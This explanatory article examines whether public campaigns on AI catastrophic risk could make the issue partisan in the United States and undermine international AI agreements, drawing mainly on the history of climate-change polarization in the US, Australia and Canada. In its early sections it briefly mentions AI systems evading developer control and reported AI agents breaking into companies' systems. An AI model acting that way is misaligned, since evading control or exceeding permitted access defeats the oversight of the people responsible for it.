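# Would a mass campaign on AI risk split the parties and weaken international AI commitments?

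## What is the worry about making AI risk a mass cause?

AI safety advocacy is the effort to get governments and companies to guard against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. For most of its history, specialists did this work in laboratories, think tanks and government offices. Since 2023, a growing number of advocates have appealed to the public through marches, hunger strikes, advertising and online video. Many of them want an international agreement to slow or halt the most dangerous kinds of AI development, which would achieve little without the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The worry is that a mass campaign might turn AI risk into a dispute between Democrats and Republicans, as happened with climate change. Other governments might then doubt that an American promise on AI would outlast the president who made it.

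### What counts as an AI catastrophe

There is no agreed threshold. California's *Labor Code section 1107* sets a fairly low one: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The AI model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carried out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Campaigners usually have something much larger in mind, up to human extinction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labor market, and they place "loss of control" among the malfunctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety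 Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with "no clear path to regaining control." Experts disagree about how likely this is. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that in September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of it "in the very near term." Five months earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole.

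### From the inside game to the street

The insider approach means seeking policy change by persuading officials, legislators, experts and companies directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over roughly a decade to urge elite institutions to take the danger seriously and to train people who then found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Transformer's article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this "inside game" with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency rules in the European Union's 2024 AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act.

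Mass mobilization means seeking policy change by enlisting large numbers of ordinary people through protest, petitions, advertising and elections. Whereas an insider tries to persuade an official, a mass campaign tries to change what the official stands to gain or lose in domestic politics, which can matter even when the official already agrees. Several organizations do both.

*Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI campaigners might learn from the protests against genetically modified crops, dates the first public protests over catastrophic AI risk to 2023. They were tiny. The British branch of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful systems, began that year with two men outside Google DeepMind's London office, as one of them told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),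 one of the oldest organizations in the field, published an article in TIME that prompted questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI had spent most of its existence on technical research, but by the spring of 2024, Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, announced that its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change." MIRI's staff had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want) in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to stop frontier development for a long while. International commitments were therefore part of the reason MIRI began appealing to the public.

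Protests about AI risk drew few people at first. In June 2025 Waging Nonviolence (2025), a publication about protest movements, wrote that there was still no movement holding AI to account. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, explained the low turnout at its protests by saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting."

On September 1, 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic, and within days Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop development and use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, while Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt if other companies would too. Trazzi fainted and stopped after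 about a week on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter went on for 30 days. The strikes got a good deal of press coverage, but according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), neither company responded.

Money also went into persuasion. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, began an advertising campaign for AI regulation. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, reported that it could cost up to $8 million and would start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute and others also began to fund online video makers, because established creators can reach far more people than a nonprofit's own channel. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while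 a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million.

Meanwhile the marches grew unevenly. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people walking past the London offices of AI companies on February 28, 2026, and called it the largest protest yet to focus on AI. Some had come for reasons other than extinction. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* quotes a speaker who listed safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art and human dignity among the marchers' concerns. Foot reported that in September, after news of AI agents breaking into companies' systems and a series of extinction warnings, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI's British branch within days. Yet a rally outside a technology conference in San Francisco that month drew only about two dozen people, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).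 *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at PauseAI's London rally of November 21 at around 1,000, though a report by the news agency Anadolu, *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, mentions only hundreds. Two weeks later hundreds more people joined a march to Downing Street that the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped organize. These crowds are small for a mass movement, and the largest gathered in Britain, while the worry is mainly about American parties.

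Campaigners have voiced this worry themselves. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI's American branch who came from environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change had become polarized in the United States and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs." Some groups have built their plans around avoiding it. Humans in Control (2026), which began in January 2026, calls itself cross-partisan. It wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 election and ultimately seeks a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. From here on, "cross-party campaign" means one that deliberately recruits and funds supporters in both parties. A campaign that only calls itself bipartisan does not qualify.

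### What it means for an issue to become partisan

People use "polarized" for several different things, and the argument about AI depends on keeping them apart.

Partisan sorting happens when people's views on an issue come to line up with the party they support. Researchers usually look for it using the partisan gap, which is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to a question. Neither has much to do with how worried the public is overall. For example, an invented poll might ask 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans two questions about AI.

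| Is this a serious danger? (invented figures) | Democrats saying yes | Republicans saying yes | Everyone | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI escaping human control | 72% | 70% | 71% | 2 points |
| Unfair AI in hiring | 40% | 6% | 23% | 34 points |

Concern about escape from control is high, and party barely predicts a person's answer. Few people are concerned about hiring, but nearly all of those who are vote the same way. Suppose the pollster returns two years later and finds 94 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans worried about escape from control. The total would still be 71 percent, but the gap between the parties would have grown from 2 points to 46. This widening is called sorting, and detecting it takes at least two polls.

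Political scientists usually distinguish two kinds of polarization, as Myrick (2026) does in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*. Ideological polarization is growing distance between the parties' policy positions, while affective polarization is growing dislike of the other party and its supporters, whatever their policies. Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, sees clear evidence that over the past three decades in the United States, ideological polarization has risen in Congress and affective polarization has risen among the public. A country can have high levels of both and still have issues on which the parties' voters agree, because nobody has yet told them they are supposed to disagree.

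An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that supporters or opponents use to decide what to think about an issue. Most people have little time to study AI policy, so they can adopt the position of a politician they trust instead. Cues can also have the opposite effect, since a voter who detests a senator may oppose a bill because that senator is enthusiastic about it. Affective polarization makes this reaction stronger. If these cues continue for long enough, one party may gain issue ownership, which is voters' settled belief that it handles the issue better than the other party.

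### Three forms of American promise

The other half of the worry concerns foreign governments. A commitment is credible if other states expect the country that made it to keep it, even after a change of government. The legal form of an American commitment partly determines how easily the next government can drop it.

To make a treaty, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, which usually means winning over some of the other party. A treaty binds the United States under international law. The Constitution does not specify how the country leaves one, and in practice presidents have withdrawn on their own authority, under the treaty's exit terms. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia, and the withdrawal took effect six months later without a Senate vote.

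*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for Congress, describes an **executive agreement** as the other route to a binding international agreement, which the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote. Some executive agreements rest on a law that Congress has passed, others on the president's own constitutional powers. A later president can generally end one by following its exit terms, but any statute Congress passed to carry it out stays in force until Congress repeals it. US participation can therefore change quickly, as it did with the Paris climate agreement. Barack Obama joined without asking the Senate, Donald Trump left, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

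**Non-binding political commitment.** The government states what it intends to do but takes on no legal duty. Such commitments do not change existing law but may carry "significant moral and political weight" (Congressional Research Service, 2015). A president can end one without any procedure by ceasing to comply. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was this kind of commitment for the United States, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. The Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at the first AI safety summit in 2023 acknowledged risks from the most advanced systems, is also non-binding.

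A determined president can therefore leave any of the three. They differ in how much notice other states get, whether leaving in the wrong way breaks international law, and how many politicians of the other party endorsed the promise. Myrick observes that presidents increasingly choose executive agreements and political commitments, which need no support from the other party and are easier to leave.

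### The argument, link by link

With these terms in hand, the worry becomes a chain of five claims.

1. **A mass campaign draws partisan cues.** As AI risk becomes more visible, politicians take positions on it, and leading figures in the two parties take opposite ones.
2. **Voters sort.** Democrats and Republicans follow those cues, and the partisan gap on AI risk widens.
3. **Officials of the two parties act differently in office.** An administration of one party adopts AI safeguards and signs agreements; its successor from the other party drops them.
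4. **Other states expect reversal.** Foreign governments notice the pattern and assume that an American promise on AI lasts until the next change of party in the White House.
5. **Other states offer less.** Because they expect the promise to lapse, they accept weaker limits on their own AI development, or sign nothing.

Each step in this argument can fail on its own. Leaders of both parties might answer a campaign with the same message, or ignore it. Voters might hear the parties' leaders disagree and keep the views they had. Officials might continue a predecessor's policy because it suits them, even if their voters disagree. Foreign governments might expect continuity despite a divided public, or expect reversal for reasons unrelated to public opinion. A government that expects reversal might still sign an agreement because it wants the restraint for its own sake or because it would benefit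 before the next election.

Chains of this kind tend to sound more probable than they are. If each of the five links had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent per link, it would have about a 3 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and real links can hold partially, since other states might offer a little less or a great deal less. A campaign could also do damage without the whole chain holding. If the first three links hold, a future administration may scrap American safeguards whatever foreign governments think, which would already be the bad outcome for someone whose main hope is a federal law.

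The chain can also start without a campaign. Companies, donors and presidents can supply partisan cues about AI, and the later links may still hold. Only the division a campaign adds counts against it. If the parties had a 50 percent chance of splitting over AI without a campaign and a 60 percent chance with one, the campaign would add ten percentage points of risk, to be weighed against whatever it gained.

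## How did climate change become a partisan issue in the United States, and did activists cause it?

Climate change is the usual example of what a mass campaign on AI might cause. In 1990, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally worried about global warming. By March 2026, 82 percent of Democrats but only 28 percent of Republicans thought that its effects had begun. Whether activists caused this split depends on how it came about. Democratic politicians may have taken up the cause and driven Republican voters away from it. Marches and petitions may have put people off. Or fossil-fuel companies and conservative groups may have organized against climate policy and persuaded Republicans that the problem was exaggerated. These explanations imply different advice for AI campaigners, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

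### How the gap grew

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that used identical wording to ask how much people worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. In 1990, party made virtually no difference to the answers. Guber also combined each person's answers on all six problems into a score from 0 to 18. The estimated gap between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat of the same age, education, income, race and gender was about 1 point in 1990, 2 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

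In 1997, Gallup began asking when the effects of global warming would start. The table gives the share of each party answering that they had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and the latest ones from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Gallup poll | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | Timing |
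|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 points | Year of the Kyoto Protocol |
| March 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 points | George W. Bush's first months in office |
| March 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 points | Bush's re-election year |
| March 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 points | Two months before Al Gore's film opened |
| March 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 points | Just after the film won an Academy Award |
| March 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 points | Five months after Gore's Nobel Peace Prize |
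| March 2009 | 68% | 32% | 36 points | Barack Obama's first months in office |
| March 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points | Cap-and-trade bill stalled in the Senate |
| March 2012 | 65% | 40% | 25 points | Democrats in Congress fairly quiet on climate |
| March 2014 | 74% | 34% | 40 points | Six months before a huge march in New York |
| March 2015 | 75% | 34% | 41 points | Six months after that march |
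| March 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 points | Obama's last full year in office |
| March 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points | Donald Trump's second term |

Gallup interviews only about 1,000 adults per poll, perhaps 300 from each party, so the gap can move by as much as ten points from one year to the next through chance alone. The overall trend is much more reliable than any single year's change. The starting point is also somewhat disputed. *Climate-Change Views*, a 2008 Gallup essay by Dunlap, put the 1997 figures at 46 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans, which would mean there was practically no gap.

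The parties began to divide around the time of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. In *The impact of the fall 1997 debate*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) tracked American opinion before and after the national debate over the treaty. Overall opinion hardly changed, but they found signs that Democrats and Republicans were moving apart as people followed the leaders they trusted. This division began only about two years after the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, announced a scientific consensus that humans were warming the planet.

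The widening gap is harder to connect to Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, which opened in May 2006. The gap had already reached 25 points that March and was no wider a year later. It then grew by ten points over the following year, when Gore and the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize. But on another Gallup question, about whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming, the gap had already grown from 10 points in 1997 to 38 in 2004.

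The next big fight was over cap-and-trade, a scheme in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell by 13 points between March 2008 and March 2010. Ten points of that drop came by March 2009, too early for the House bill to have contributed. Obama's election, the recession and a June 2008 Senate debate on an earlier bill all happened early enough to have contributed to those ten points.

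The partisan gap grew again after 2016, during Trump's two terms and Biden's. Gallup reports that between 2009 and 2016 an average of 49 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans worried "a great deal" about climate change. Since 2017 the averages have been 69 percent for Democrats and 11 percent for Republicans, and in 2026 the Republican figure fell to 6 percent, the lowest on record.

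Much of the partisan split came from Democrats changing their views, so a Republican backlash cannot fully explain it. Between 1997 and 2008, the gap between the parties on whether warming had begun grew by 30 points, 24 of them because more Democrats came to believe it had. Republicans moved more on whether the news exaggerates warming. The share who thought so rose from 37 to 59 percent among Republicans and fell from 27 to 17 percent among Democrats.

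The Pew Research Center words its questions differently and finds similar divisions. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports the results of Pew's March 2026 survey, in which 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. In the same survey, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little about climate change. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

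Yet 54 percent of Republicans and 92 percent of Democrats in the same survey supported American participation in international climate efforts. A Republican president had just taken the country out of the Paris Agreement for the second time, abandoning the kind of international commitment that a small majority of his party's supporters said they wanted.

### What politicians said

Politicians divided before the public did. In 1990, the House passed amendments to the Clean Air Act by 401 votes to 25, and 89 senators voted for them, including Mitch McConnell, who later led the Senate Republicans. Jim Inhofe, who co-sponsored the bill in the House, threw a snowball on the Senate floor in 2015 to cast doubt on global warming. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress by how often they vote for environmental protection. According to Dunlap, the parties'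 scores had differed modestly since 1970, and the difference became noticeable after Republicans won the House in 1994. In 1997, ordinary Democrats and Republicans still gave nearly the same answers about warming.

This order of events fits the idea that voters take cues from politicians but does not prove it. Activists and primary voters are few but follow politics closely, so they could have pushed politicians toward the extremes without affecting a national poll.

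In *'Time to Wake Up'*, Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020) analyzed 2,727 speeches from the floor of Congress between 1996 and 2015 that mentioned climate change, global warming or greenhouse gases at least twice. They used a statistical model to group words that tend to occur together into 18 topics. In 1996, Democrats and Republicans gave these topics about the same attention, but they diverged over the following years. Republicans spent more of their time on cap-and-trade, international accords, energy production and attacks on climate science, while Democrats talked more about extreme weather, public health and green jobs.

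Gasoline cost nearly $4 a gallon when the Senate took up a cap-and-trade bill in June 2008, and many Democrats did not want to defend a policy that would raise energy bills. Guber and colleagues found that Democrats remained largely silent during the debate and left their opponents to describe the bill to the public. Republicans called it "cap-and-tax". At least in Congress, this looks more like a party that left the other side's message unanswered than one that alienated voters by talking too much about climate policy.

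*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared climate change with evolution to find out whether cues of this kind change what voters believe. Scientists agree about both subjects and many conservatives doubt both, but politicians argue far less about evolution. How much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their skepticism about climate change, and it had no influence on their views of evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, or rejected whatever liberals believed, we would expect their exposure to political news to matter about equally for the two subjects.

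Tesler checked this result in three other ways. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who followed politics closely were *more* likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. In a comparison of countries, only in the United States did greater interest in politics significantly predict both more skepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. Surveys do also find left-right divisions in Australia and Canada. A national survey experiment suggested that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not similarly reduce doubts about evolution.

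*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) offers the most direct support for the claim that climate advocates made climate change a partisan issue. It argues that Republican voters became skeptical of climate change mainly in reaction to cues from Democratic politicians.

Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of public climate skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986 to 2014. They also used software to track how often news coverage carried cues from each party's politicians, along with other things that might affect skepticism. Comparing the two series can show whether cues increase before skepticism does or only afterward. Changes in skepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with cues from politicians, especially Democrats. Because an association over time can mislead, they also ran an experiment on party cues with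 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They report that it adds to the evidence that the cues cause skepticism.

This is serious evidence, but it has limits. Democrats tend to appear in climate news when a treaty or bill is near, which is also when companies and conservative groups work hardest to stop it. A study of news coverage over time therefore cannot easily separate a reaction against Democrats from the effect of their opponents' campaign. The experiment avoids this problem, but seeing one cue in an online survey is not much like hearing hundreds over a decade, and people who take surveys on Mechanical Turk are not a random sample of Americans. A Republican backlash also cannot explain why Democrats became so much more convinced, although the same cues might if Democrats followed the politicians whom Republicans reacted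 against.

Another analysis seems at first to conflict with theirs. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins combined 74 polls from 2002 to 2010 to see what raised or lowered the public's sense of threat from climate change. According to Guber's *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2017), they considered extreme weather, scientific information, the volume of media coverage and advocacy on both sides. The two strongest influences were statements by congressional Democrats, which raised concern, and Republican votes in Congress, which lowered it. Democrats may have made some people more worried and others more skeptical, since the number who are very worried and the number who think climate change is a hoax can both grow if people in the middle choose sides.

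Tesler's findings and those of Merkley and Stecula suggest different tactics. Campaigners should find Republican politicians to speak for them if Republican voters listen mainly to Republicans, but it may matter more to keep Democrats from becoming the most prominent advocates if those voters mainly react against Democrats. The 2008 presidential election offered a rough test, because the Republican nominee, John McCain, was a leading supporter of limits on carbon emissions. Dunlap wondered at the time whether Republican voters would move toward McCain's position, but the share of them who thought warming had begun was ten points lower the following March. Support from one politician, even the nominee, was evidently not enough when much of the party and most conservative commentators were sending the opposite cue.

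### The organized opposition

Opponents of climate policy began to organize well before the public divided. Guber notes that historians tentatively point to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments opened the first UN climate treaty for signature, as one of the events that alarmed conservative foundations and think tanks, which feared international regulation. Between 1990 and 1997, conservatives fought what became the Kyoto Protocol by attacking its cost and disputing the science behind it. Several commentators, including the radio host Rush Limbaugh, took up the subject in those years. In 2002, the consultant Frank Luntz wrote a memo advising Republican candidates on how to reassure voters about the environment while opposing environmental policies.

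This effort grew after Obama's election. Dunlap and colleagues describe a "denial countermovement" of fossil-fuel corporations, the US Chamber of Commerce, conservative think tanks and media, and a few contrarian scientists. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, joined in 2009. A donor network led by the businessmen Charles and David Koch funded Americans for Prosperity, one of the main groups behind the Tea Party. The group helped turn protesters' anger against the climate bill.

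Much of the argument for industry influence rests on who paid, what they said and when they said it. This shows a motive and an effort, but not how many minds they changed. One pattern in the polls does fit the explanation well. A central aim of the opposition was to persuade people that scientists disagreed about global warming. The share of Republicans who thought most scientists believed warming was occurring was higher in 2008 than in 1997, but it then fell from 54 percent in 2008 to 38 percent in March 2010. Nothing had happened in climate science to justify such a fall, but in late 2009 somebody leaked emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and skeptics used them to allege fraud. The figure among Democrats also fell, from 75 to 68 percent, so the message, the emails or both seem to have reached beyond Republicans.

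Common Dreams (2013) reported on a study that surveyed more than 1,000 Americans in 2008 and 2011. People who relied on conservative media such as Fox News and Rush Limbaugh trusted scientists less, and the researchers concluded that this lower trust made them less likely to believe in global warming. The effect probably runs in both directions, because people who already doubt global warming have a reason to prefer outlets that cast doubt on it.

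In 1974, the sociologists Dunlap and Gale predicted that business would not willingly accept the cost of environmental protection. The Kyoto Protocol threatened to impose such costs, and governments negotiated it without a mass movement behind it in the United States. If the prospect of binding rules is what provoked industry's opposition to climate policy, then an insider campaign for strict AI rules will provoke opposition too as soon as it gets close to succeeding. Campaigning quietly might delay organized opposition, but it is hard to see how it would prevent it.

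### Parties that were already moving apart

Some of the partisan division over climate change would probably have developed even without climate advocates or their opponents. From the 1970s onward, conservative Southerners left the Democratic Party, moderates almost vanished from the Republican Party, and the parties came to disagree about more and more subjects. Guber found that by 2010 Republicans had also become less worried than Democrats about toxic waste and the loss of tropical rainforests, though neither issue had attracted a campaign like the one around global warming. A similar division appeared over COVID-19. Oreskes and Conway (2022), who study attacks on science, see a crisis of trust in science among conservatives, but not in general, with climate change and the pandemic as the main examples.

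General polarization cannot fully explain why climate change became one of the most partisan issues. Guber compared global warming with about a dozen other national problems in 2010, including health care, terrorism and illegal immigration, and found the parties furthest apart on global warming. The most likely issue-specific causes are cues from politicians and organized opposition, but their effects are hard to separate because each reinforces the other.

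### Did marches do it?

There is little evidence on protest itself. Merkley and Stecula measured cues in the news, Tesler studied political rhetoric, and Guber, Bohr and Dunlap analyzed speeches. The 74-poll study took account of advocacy and found that conflict between the parties in Congress mattered more. None of these studies isolates the effect of street protests, so the best check available is to compare dates.

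The first Earth Day, in April 1970, was among the largest demonstrations the country had seen, and bipartisan legislation followed. That year the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act with no votes against, only one member of the House opposed them, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed them. According to Guber, public concern was strong enough to limit the usual disagreement between the parties for a while, but that concern weakened once people's attention moved elsewhere. Cooperation was easier then than it would be now because both parties contained liberals and conservatives, but this is still a clear case of mass mobilization occurring alongside broad agreement.

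The parties split over global warming before activists held large marches about it. The partisan gap had already reached 41 points in March 2010, almost three years before 35,000 people gathered in Washington on February 17, 2013, for what Dunlap and colleagues call the largest rally on global warming in American history. There had been smaller demonstrations, but the main environmental organizations spent the years around 2009 working with corporate leaders on legislation. Some critics later blamed the failure of the cap-and-trade bill on the organizations' neglect of grassroots support. The big protests of 2009 were held by the Tea Party, which opposed the bill.

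After shrinking to 25 points by 2012, the partisan gap on whether warming had begun was back at 40 two years later, which could suggest that the marches widened it. The gap on whether humans are the main cause grew from 32 points in March 2012 to 42 in March 2013, the month after the Washington rally. Nearly all of that change came from Democrats, whose belief in human causation rose by nine points while the Republican figure fell by one. The rally is only one possible reason, since Hurricane Sandy and Obama's re-election fell within the same twelve months. If it had any effect, it persuaded Democrats rather than alienating Republicans. The much larger People's Climate March brought hundreds of thousands of people to New York in September 2014. The gap on whether warming had begun was 40 points before that march, 41 points six months after it and 34 points a year later.

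Mobilization therefore came too late to have *started* the division, but whether it has made the division worse since 2016 is much less clear. The gap grew by another 20 points in that period (13 counting from 2015). Activists held school strikes and disruptive protests during those years, but a president also mocked the issue and withdrew from climate agreements. Annual national polls are not enough to separate the effects of activism from those of the president.

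Gore is the hardest case to classify. His film reached a mass audience years before the marches did, so it was the closest thing to a mass campaign while the parties were dividing over climate change. Guber is tempted to think that he emboldened the opposition, and Republican politicians certainly enjoyed targeting him. After heavy snow in Washington in February 2010, Inhofe's family built an igloo and named it Gore's new home. But Gore had also been the Democratic presidential candidate in 2000, and for many Republicans anything he championed would have looked like a Democratic cause. His example is a strong reason for AI campaigners not to choose a prominent partisan as their leading spokesperson, but a much weaker reason not to campaign.

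A campaign could also divide people more indirectly, by getting them to pay attention to an issue. Dunlap and colleagues report that in Gallup polls from 2010 to 2016, among people who said they did not understand global warming very well, 68 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans thought its effects had begun, a gap of 28 points. Among those who said they understood it very well, the figures were 76 and 25 percent, a gap of 51 points. (People rated their own understanding, which may not match what they actually knew.) Republicans who followed the issue had learned, among other things, their party's position on it. In the 1990s, by contrast, Tesler found that attentive conservatives were more inclined than liberals to believe the scientists. A campaign that draws attention to an issue is likely to divide people if party leaders are already fighting over it, and much less likely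 to if they are not.

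## What happened to climate policy in Australia and Canada once the parties divided?

The US Congress never put a price on carbon, so no new government there could repeal one. Australia and Canada both introduced carbon prices. Australia's lasted two years, and Canada's charge on consumers lasted six before the party that had created it ended it. Canada also became the first country to leave the Kyoto Protocol.

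### Australia

Before Australia's 2007 election, both the Labor Party and its main rival, the Coalition, promised emissions trading (cap-and-trade). The Coalition is a long-standing alliance of the Liberal Party, which is conservative despite its name, and the rural National Party. *The influence of political leaders on climate change attitudes* (Kousser and Tranter, 2018) describes how the agreement broke down. Labor won, and in 2009 the new government negotiated the details with the Liberal leader, Malcolm Turnbull. Many of Turnbull's legislators thought the plan went too far. That December they replaced him with Tony Abbott by a single vote, and a day later the Senate rejected the scheme. The five Greens senators also voted against it, because they thought it too weak. Two Liberals had voted in favor, so the Greens' votes would have been enough to pass it.

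Prime Minister Kevin Rudd shelved the plan in early 2010 and lost the Labor leadership to Julia Gillard in June. Gillard promised before the August election not to introduce a carbon tax, but she then needed the Greens to form a minority government and agreed with them on a carbon price. From July 2012, several hundred of the country's largest emitters had to pay 23 Australian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. A trading scheme was to replace the fixed price in 2015. Abbott called the price a "carbon tax", put it at the center of his 2013 election campaign and won. The Senate blocked repeal until newly elected senators took their seats in July 2014, and Parliament abolished the price that month.

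Australia's carbon price did reduce emissions a little. *Impact of the carbon price on Australia's electricity demand, supply and emissions* (O'Gorman and Jotzo, 2014) compares the two years of the carbon price with the two years before it. Emissions in the main electricity market fell by 29 million tonnes, or 8.2 percent. O'Gorman and Jotzo attribute 11 to 17 million tonnes of this to the price, roughly 1 to 1.5 percent of national emissions. They warn that the price's effect is hard to separate from other causes over so short a period.

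They also think the price had little effect on which power stations companies built, because nobody could be sure it would last. The Coalition had said all along that it would repeal the scheme, and when the price took effect, two years before the repeal, a substantial share of experts, including some in industry, already expected this to happen. A year after the repeal, Renew Economy's *One year on from the carbon price, Australia's emissions rebound is clear* reported that emissions were rising again.

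Some climate policy survived Abbott. His government cut the renewable electricity target in 2015 but did not abolish it. In 2016, with Turnbull back as leader and now prime minister, the Coalition ratified the Paris Agreement and began to limit emissions from the largest industrial sites through the safeguard mechanism. In 2021 it adopted the goal of net zero by 2050, when Australia would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emitted.

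Labor returned to power in 2022 and wrote two targets into law: a 43 percent cut in emissions by 2030 and net zero by 2050 (Jacobs, *Modelling the Impact of Carbon Pricing on Australia's Electricity Markets*, 2025). This time the Greens voted for the law, though they considered the 2030 target too low. Nearly all of the Coalition voted against the law, although the Coalition had adopted the net zero goal itself a year earlier.

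The Coalition then lost the 2025 election heavily, and that November the Nationals and then the Liberals abandoned net zero. By September 2026 they were promising to undo most of Australia's climate policy within 30 days of winning power (Hannam, *Dumb and desperate*, 2026). The policies they would undo include the 2022 law and the safeguard mechanism (MacroBusiness, *Coalition sound and fury about energy nothing*, 2026). Labor is still in office, so for now this is only a threat, but companies planning a power station or a steelworks have seen the Coalition carry out such a threat before.

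### Canada

Canada's parties fought first over a treaty and later over a tax. In 2002 the Liberals, Canada's center-left party, asked the House of Commons to endorse the Kyoto Protocol. The House did so by 195 votes to 77, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Endorse Kyoto Protocol* (2002), and the government ratified the treaty a week later. Most of the public supported the protocol, but support fell 12 points over the months of debate, according to Ipsos-Reid's *Support (74%) for Kyoto Accord Softens Since June (86%) but Remains Strong* (2002). When people were asked to choose in November, 49 percent preferred a homegrown plan and 43 percent preferred ratification, according to Ipsos-Reid's *Support (74%) Remains High for Kyoto Protocol* (2002).

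The Liberals did little to meet Canada's target under the Kyoto Protocol, and the Conservatives, who took office in 2006, said they would not try. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the treaty. He told Parliament that this "formalizes what we have said since 2006," as quoted by IISD (2011), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. Kent argued that the treaty could not work because it did not require the United States or China to cut emissions. The withdrawal took effect a year later. It probably made little direct difference to Canada's emissions, because the government had stopped trying to comply years earlier.

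The Liberals returned to power under Justin Trudeau in 2015, and in 2019 they introduced a charge on fuel in provinces without a comparable policy. The charge began at 20 Canadian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide and reached 80 dollars in 2024. The government returned most of the money to households as rebates. Large industrial emitters paid under a separate system.

Canada's parties seemed for a while to be converging, as the Conservative leader, Erin O'Toole, ran in the 2021 election on a form of consumer carbon pricing. The party lost, removed O'Toole, and in 2022 chose Pierre Poilievre, whose slogan was "axe the tax". Environics Institute's *Addressing climate change in the Canadian federation* (2024) describes growing polarization over the carbon tax as the federal Conservatives and many provincial premiers attacked it while inflation was high. In March 2024 the Conservatives tried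 to bring down the government over the tax and failed.

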